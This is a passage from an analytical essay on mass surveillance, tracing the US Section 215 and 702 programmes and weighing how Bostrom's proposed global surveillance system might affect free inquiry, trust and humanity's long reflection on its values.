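One surveillance programme relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk after the attacks of 2001, and used Section 215 to do so from 2006. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Congress renewed Section 215 several times while the bulk programme was secret, so most voters did not know that their representatives were extending it.

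In June 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the agency's telephone records programme. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that its surveillance programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities, but later accepted that the telephone records had been important in only one or two. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified files, examined the cases in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

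In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The section expired at the start of June, and Congress restored it a day later with a ban on bulk collection. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected with a specific target. The agency abandoned this smaller programme in 2019, after technical problems led it to collect records it was not entitled to. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it.

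Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted much longer. Since 2008 it has let the government obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government also collects messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

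Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, complains that agencies have extended a temporary counterterrorism power to drugs and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026).

In 2026 the renewals stopped, at least for a time. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April, and lawmakers could not agree whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. Congress extended it by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then until June. Negotiations broke down when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The law lapsed on 12 June, the first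 time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline, as Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. A special court had approved the latest yearly certifications on 17 March, so the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected.

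Before the lapse, two Senate committee chairmen also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that once the existing orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Supporters want to restore Section 702 before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Congress takes office, because the incoming members are likely to demand reforms. Negotiators had not decided by mid-November.

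The two programmes differed in how useful they seemed. After the oversight board's findings, defenders of bulk telephone records collection had little evidence that it was useful, and a less intrusive replacement was available. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevents, but such heavy use makes it much harder to give up.

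Expiry dates have forced Congress to debate Section 702 repeatedly, even though they have not ended it. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the decline had begun before the new law.

### How far the American cases carry over

These cases suggest that a democracy can end a surveillance programme when outsiders can examine its results, courts can rule against it and the public knows it exists. Two programmes in one country are too few to estimate how likely that is. Both also operated under conditions that might not hold for Bostrom's system. The United States could risk ending bulk collection because the terrorist attack it feared would have been terrible but survivable. If officials could credibly warn that one mistake might kill billions,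 few legislators would vote to let the surveillance power expire.

Some international controls have ended on schedule, while others have been extended indefinitely. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and agreed to inspections for 13 years. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the American government accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, neither side still had the right under the treaty to send inspectors. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

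A worldwide system would be harder to end than any of these. If a global authority ran it, no single legislature could repeal it. If separate states ran it, each might refuse to stop before the others did, as the United States and the Soviet Union each refused to go first over the Baruch Plan. The cameras and software would also remain usable after the law changed, so ending the system permanently would require dismantling the equipment and checking that nobody had kept a copy of the software.

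The system's everyday benefits could be a further obstacle. If the High-tech Panopticon cut crime as much as Bostrom expects, switching it off would mean accepting more murders and burglaries, even after scientists had developed a defence against the black ball. Voters might therefore decide to keep the surveillance even if they were free to end it.

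## What permanent surveillance would do to later reflection on values

Voters who kept a surveillance system because it cut crime would be weighing safety against privacy and freedom. If the system had run for generations, they would have formed their views on that trade-off under surveillance. The same difficulty would affect every question in the long reflection, the period in which humanity would work out what it ought to value.

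### How security could help

People must survive to reflect on their values, and they have little time for it when they are at war or short of food. If reflection takes centuries, a world without such surveillance that faces even a 1 per cent annual risk of devastation is unlikely to finish it undisturbed. Bostrom also says that stronger global governance could prevent ordinary wars, calm nationalist hatreds and perhaps, over time, give people a wider sense of solidarity. People who no longer fear their neighbours may find it easier to consider their neighbours' interests.

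Surveillance could even protect free speech against private violence. In 2004 a man murdered the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh over a film that criticized the treatment of women in Islam. In 2022 an attacker stabbed the novelist Salman Rushdie on stage and blinded him in one eye. A system that stopped nearly all would-be killers would have protected both men.

In the most hopeful version of the argument, the regime would suppress only what nearly everyone rejects. A ban on building weapons of mass destruction would leave people free to argue about justice, religion, animals, population size and even surveillance itself.

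Ord and MacAskill want humanity to survive and also to reflect before it commits itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants this reflection to reach well beyond professional philosophers and to be rigorous, not just polite, because its conclusions should still look right in the distant future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats a full long reflection as an ideal that the world may only approximate. He hopes for a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and institutions tend to win out over time, and he thinks free speech, fairly free migration and varied political experiments would help create one.

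On these accounts, people must be able to voice unpopular opinions, see how other ways of life turn out, follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion and act on what they decide. A regime could keep everyone alive for centuries without allowing any of this.

### Reading and speaking under observation

Bostrom himself notes that people who believe everything they say is on the record might censor themselves and become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He adds that an intolerant majority could press its views on the rest, because people with unusual beliefs or habits could no longer remain anonymous.

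Researchers could look for this effect after June 2013, when millions of people learned at once from Edward Snowden's disclosures that the American government was monitoring the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures than before.

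A simple average can be misleading if readership was already changing, so Penney also estimated the sudden change in June 2013 separately from the trends before and after it.

| Group of articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 terrorism articles | down more than 30% | no significant change |
| The same without the article on Hamas | down 24% | from rising to falling |
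| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | down 25% | from rising to falling |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | down 7%, not significant | no significant change |
| Articles on infrastructure security | down 2%, not significant | no significant change |
| All English Wikipedia | down 15% | still rising |

The fall in readership across Wikipedia could explain more than half of the 24 per cent drop, leaving about 10 percentage points unexplained. A chilling effect is more plausible because comparison articles on related but less alarming subjects lost few readers.

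The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The trend in page views turns downwards only after Penney removes the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Removing it is reasonable, but the data cover only 14 months after the disclosures. They record page views rather than people, so they don't show whether many readers looked up a little less or a few stopped altogether. There was no true control group, since the surveillance could have affected anyone. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

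Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they followed 282 search terms in eleven countries and had independent raters judge how sensitive each term was. People became less likely to use terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall in such searches at 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change, which it said appeared in the United States but not elsewhere. The later abstract says the result held across countries, so where the effect occurred is less certain than that it was small.

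Tucker had thought it quite possible that there would be no effect. In a message published by Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, she notes that the disclosures might have interested few people.

These studies measure what people looked up. An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) comes closer to measuring the suppression of minority opinion. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitored the internet, and asked participants how willing they would be to discuss American air strikes on Facebook. Among those who thought the surveillance was justified, participants who expected others to disagree with them became less willing to speak. The experiment measured only stated willingness to discuss one topic, but it suggests that a surveillance system may silence some of its own supporters.

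Some well-known evidence that being watched changes people's behavior has held up badly. In a 2006 study, Melissa Bateson and colleagues found that people paid nearly three times as much for drinks in a university coffee room when a picture of eyes, rather than flowers, hung above the price list. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many later experiments and found that such images did not make people more generous. But a picture of eyes is a very weak form of surveillance, so these results tell us little about how people would behave in front of a camera that can summon the police.

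### When a small effect matters

A fall of 10 or 25 per cent leaves most readers in place, but it could decide whether a new moral idea spreads or dies out. Suppose that each person who holds the idea passes it on to 1.2 people in the next generation. After ten generations, it has about six times as many supporters as at the start. If fear of being noticed cuts the number persuaded by 25 per cent, each supporter passes it on to only 0.9 people, and after ten generations about a third of the original number remain. An idea that each supporter passed on to two people would still grow quickly after the same cut, so self-censorship would mainly harm ideas that were already struggling.

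Jeremy Bentham, who designed the original panopticon, wrote an essay around 1785 arguing that sex between men should not be a crime. English law then punished it with death, and Bentham did not publish the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978. He could still work out the argument because nobody was watching him write. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, a camera around his neck would have recorded every page. The software might not have flagged the essay, but Bentham would have had to rely on that when he wrote it.

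People might also get used to being watched. Dormandy argues in *Digital whiplash* that digital surveillance gives off few signs that people can sense, so they know about it only in theory and feel little urge to respond. A camera around the neck would be much harder to forget, but within a generation people might stop noticing sensors built into walls. They would then censor themselves less, but they would also be less likely to ask whether the sensors should be there.

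Dormandy also worries that detailed profiles make it easier to manipulate how people deliberate without their knowledge. A regime with recordings of everyone's life could learn which arguments move each person and use them to produce the moral agreement it wanted. She also argues that constant use of digital devices weakens the capacity for sustained thought, but the evidence for lasting damage is disputed. She cites a 2009 study that linked heavy use of several media at once with distractibility, but two replications by Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein in 2017 largely failed to reproduce the link.

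### Trust where there were more informers

Bostrom suggests that effective surveillance could increase trust, because people who need not fear crime can deal more freely with strangers. The best evidence on the long-term effect comes from East Germany, and it suggests that surveillance reduces trust.

In the 1980s about 1 per cent of East Germans secretly informed for the Stasi. Simply comparing places with many and few informers would be unreliable, since the Stasi might have recruited more heavily where people already distrusted the state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares counties on either side of Stasi district borders. Each district office chose its own strategy, while Berlin decided nearly everything else centrally, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border while other policies stayed the same.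 To remove the influence of local unrest, the paper uses only the part of each county's informer density that can be predicted from the rest of its district.

They then examined survey answers from after reunification. Raising a county's density of informers by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. If trust follows a bell curve, the typical person in the more heavily watched county would be at about the 46th percentile of trust in the less watched one. People in more heavily watched counties were also more willing to retaliate when wronged, less interested in politics and less likely to vote. They earned 84 euros a month less on average and spent more time unemployed. The loss of trust came before the economic damage.

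The effect on trust is modest for any one person, but it outlasted the Stasi. A conversation meant to include all of humanity depends on strangers being willing to listen to one another, so ending a surveillance system might not immediately restore the conditions for open debate.

The study can only compare more surveillance with less, because every county had informers. The informers were also friends, neighbours and colleagues, and after 1991 people could read their files and find out who had betrayed them. Surveillance by cameras and software involves no such betrayal, so it might do less harm to trust between citizens.

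The claims have also shifted between versions. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2015), in *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, reported fewer patents per head where there had been more informers, which would matter a great deal for new ideas. Their 2019 summary does not mention patents. The finding on trust remained in the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2021). The economist Morgan Kelly warned in 2019 that researchers often exaggerate the certainty of this general kind of work, because neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. Lichter and colleagues say their results hold under several ways of calculating the uncertainty.

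### Experiments in living

People may not be able to tell which values are better by argument alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that while people are imperfect there should be "different experiments of living", just as there should be different opinions. Others can then see how a way of life works in practice. For example, opponents of women's suffrage predicted that it would damage families. After New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, people in other countries could check whether that had happened there.

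A single government would run fewer such experiments. If each of 200 countries independently had a 1 per cent chance per decade of trying some unusual reform, the chance that at least one tried it within ten years would be 87 per cent. A single world government with the same 1 per cent chance per decade would take 1,000 years on average. The true gap is smaller because real countries copy one another. Bostrom shares the concern, writing that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow a trial that revealed something better.

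This need not happen under the narrow authority Bostrom describes, which would leave most matters to states. Countries could still try different tax systems, schools and constitutions. But none could try living without the required monitoring, which is the experiment people would most need to see when deciding whether to keep the surveillance. They could learn how an unwatched society felt only from history books about people with different technology and dangers.

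Mill thought society could use force to prevent harm to others, and he accepted that the authorities may act before a crime. But he warned that the preventive function of government is "far more liable to be abused" than the punishment of crimes, because almost any freedom could make some offence easier. For the sale of poisons, he preferred a register of buyers, quantities and purposes to a rule requiring a doctor's approval. DNA suppliers take much the same approach when they check their customers. The High-tech Panopticon goes far beyond this, since it treats every activity as possible preparation for a crime.

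### Ideas as black balls

The regime might restrict thought as well as action, because Bostrom's definition of technology includes ideologies, concepts and memes. In one of his scenarios, a "runaway mob" grows by killing anyone it meets who refuses to join. Bostrom suggests that an invention could make such destructive social patterns spread more easily, and states might then need unprecedented powers of "surveillance and social control" to contain them. In this case the danger is a way of organizing people, and the authorities would have to notice it while people were still talking about it.

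Even a ban on purely technical knowledge can limit political debate. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work, and the US government sued to stop it. Morland argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on without challenge. Citizens cannot easily judge whether a secret is worth keeping if they aren't allowed to know what it is, and a government that wants to avoid criticism can classify more and more information.

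Some ideas in moral philosophy also look dangerous. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity gradually died out, though he does not advocate killing anyone. A serious inquiry into what the future should contain would have to consider his argument, if only to explain what is wrong with it. A security agency might instead see it as a possible motive for the apocalyptic residual.

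The agency would have some statistical justification for watching people who read such arguments. Bostrom's figure for would-be attackers is one in a million people, or 8,200 worldwide. Suppose that a million people read the arguments with interest and that one in 10,000 of them is a would-be attacker. A reader would then be a hundred times as likely as the average person to be dangerous, but the group would contain only 100 of the world's attackers, or about 1.2 per cent, along with 999,900 innocent readers. Watching them all closely would add very little security and could frighten many people away from a legitimate question.

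Defenders of Bostrom can reply that his argument supports the power to stop destructive actions, not the power to police beliefs. A rule could forbid instructions for making a weapon while protecting every moral and political conclusion, however repellent. This would settle most cases, but it would work less well when an idea was itself the weapon, as in the runaway mob scenario, or when officials regarded a protected opinion as the first sign of an attack.

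### The 99 per cent test

The hopeful case assumes that the regime would suppress only what nearly everyone rejects. Bostrom's figure of more than 99 per cent comes from his description of present-day states, which he says cannot reliably prevent acts that so large a majority strongly opposes. He later asks for the capacity to suppress activities that a "very large supermajority" strongly disapproves of, but he doesn't propose a law that would limit the system to those activities. A camera that can recognize bomb-making can also recognize things that 60 per cent of people dislike, so the limit would hold only if the people in charge respected it.

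If a government adopted the threshold as law, someone would have to measure opinion very precisely, since one per cent of the world's population is 82 million people. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in several online opt-in polls gave bogus answers. Even in panels recruited by post, about 1 per cent did. An ordinary poll therefore cannot distinguish 98.5 per cent opposition from 99.5 per cent.

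The result would also depend on how the question described the act. Nearly everyone opposes terrorism, but people disagree about who is a terrorist. Nelson Mandela remained on an American terrorism watch list until 2008, long after he had won the Nobel Peace Prize and served as South Africa's president.

Past moral minorities would have fared unevenly:

- **Marriage between races.** Gallup found in 1958 that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94 per cent did. The 99 per cent rule would have protected these couples, although many states at the time had laws against their marriages.
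- **Helping slaves escape.** In 1860 about one in eight people in the United States was enslaved. If the count included them, the rule would have protected anyone who helped them flee. If it included only voters, a southern state might have claimed near unanimity.
- **Denying Christian doctrine.** Scotland hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy in 1697, after he had mocked the Bible and denied the Trinity. It is easy to believe that more than 99 per cent of Scots strongly disapproved.

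The threshold protects a minority much better than ordinary majority rule does, but it works best once the minority has grown. Suppose a new practice begins with 100 people and its following doubles every ten years. It would take almost 200 years to reach 1 per cent of today's world population. During that time, the practice would be safe if most other people were indifferent to it, but not if they found it disgusting.

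Bostrom adds in brackets that the disapproval should also extend to "power-weighted domestic stakeholders". Read literally, this gives powerful people a second form of protection. Under the rule, a group that made up half a per cent of the population could lose its freedom if it had no influence, but not if it controlled the army or the banks.

Self-censorship could also corrupt the measurement. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real opinions under social pressure "preference falsification", and argues that it helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. If 5 per cent of people privately approved of a practice but four out of five of them were afraid to say so, even a perfectly conducted poll would find only 1 per cent support. By frightening more people, the system would make opinion look more unanimous, and the rule would then allow it to suppress more.

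### Who could act on the conclusions

Even if the reflection went well despite all this, and most people concluded that permanent surveillance was wrong, the people who controlled the system would still have to agree to dismantle it. They would be judging an argument against their own power, and they would know more about the supposed danger than anyone who disagreed with them.

Dividing control among several institutions doesn't necessarily make the surveillance easier to end. If five institutions must all consent to end it, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 3 per cent. If any two of them could end it, the chance would be 81 per cent, but the system would also be less secure, because an attacker who influenced two institutions could switch it off.

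If people who had always lived under surveillance concluded that it was right, that conclusion would also be hard to interpret. They might have weighed the arguments well or merely adapted to the only life they knew. One way to find out would be to ask people who had grown up without surveillance, but a permanent worldwide system would leave no such people.

### Would reflection itself need a world government?

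These difficulties matter only if a long reflection could go well without surveillance. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that it could. In a 2021 blog post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he argues that large irreversible changes are common and usually come from many small choices that reinforce one another. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change that is extremely hard to undo. The spread of cities, contraception and the internet fits his description, since no authority decided on any of them as a whole.

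Delaying irreversible change for centuries would require controlling these ordinary choices. Hanson thinks this would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that it could fairly be called world government. In his view, the long reflection would cause much of what Bostrom's critics fear, even in a world with no black balls.

Ord's own description partly answers this. Science, trade and the pursuit of justice could continue while humanity reflects, and people would need to be confident only about the broad direction before each bold and irreversible step. Banning a few such steps, such as releasing self-replicating probes into space, would require less control than banning social change. This reply works if the irreversible steps are few and easy to identify, but Hanson argues that many of them are not recognizable as steps.

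MacAskill's looser ideal avoids more of the objection, because people in a morally exploratory world would welcome change and try only to keep any one set of values from taking over permanently. He admits that this creates a "lock-in paradox", since people might have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free debate, to prevent a worse lock-in later. Supporters of either version can add that unrestrained competition may not keep the future open, because the most aggressive societies could outgrow the rest and their values could win without anyone having reflected on them.

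The 99 per cent rule also conflicts with a strict long reflection. Far more than 1 per cent of people might want to leave for another star or alter their children's genes, and a regime that kept to the rule could not stop them. To protect the reflection in the sense Hanson criticizes, the regime would have to suppress acts that many people thought were good. Someone who accepts surveillance because it would stop only acts that almost everyone condemns therefore cannot count on it to preserve humanity's other options.

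### What protecting reflection would cost

A legal guarantee protecting moral and political argument would probably weaken security the least. On the illustrative figures above, a regime that ignored its citizens' philosophical reading would lose a clue to about 1.2 per cent of attackers, many of whom it might catch by other means. The difficulty would be getting people to believe the guarantee. Penney notes the lack of evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, yet readers seem to have avoided some articles. Encrypted searches that outsiders can check might reassure people more than a promise.

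Private rooms would offer stronger protection. People could enter a room without cameras or microphones after passing a detector that kept out weapon materials. In the "easy nukes" scenario, plotters could talk there but would have to build the bomb elsewhere, under surveillance. The authorities would lose any clues they might have overheard. If overheard talk were the only clue to one attacker in a hundred, 82 of the world's 8,200 attackers would escape detection. The loss would be greater for a pathogen, because a door detector could easily miss a tiny sample.

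Separate countries could also keep their own laws, parliaments and courts while sharing one narrow search for weapons. This would preserve rival political systems while weakening detection only slightly, although the countries might respond more slowly in an emergency and some might cheat. It would still leave no example of a society without the search.

To learn how an unwatched society lives, the world would need communities exempt from monitoring. If the authorities chose 10,000 people by lottery, the community would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a would-be attacker at Bostrom's rate. A hundred such communities, with a million people in all, would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Open applications would be much riskier than a lottery, because attackers would apply. People might accept these odds if the feared weapon could destroy one city, but they would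 find it much harder if a single attacker could kill billions.
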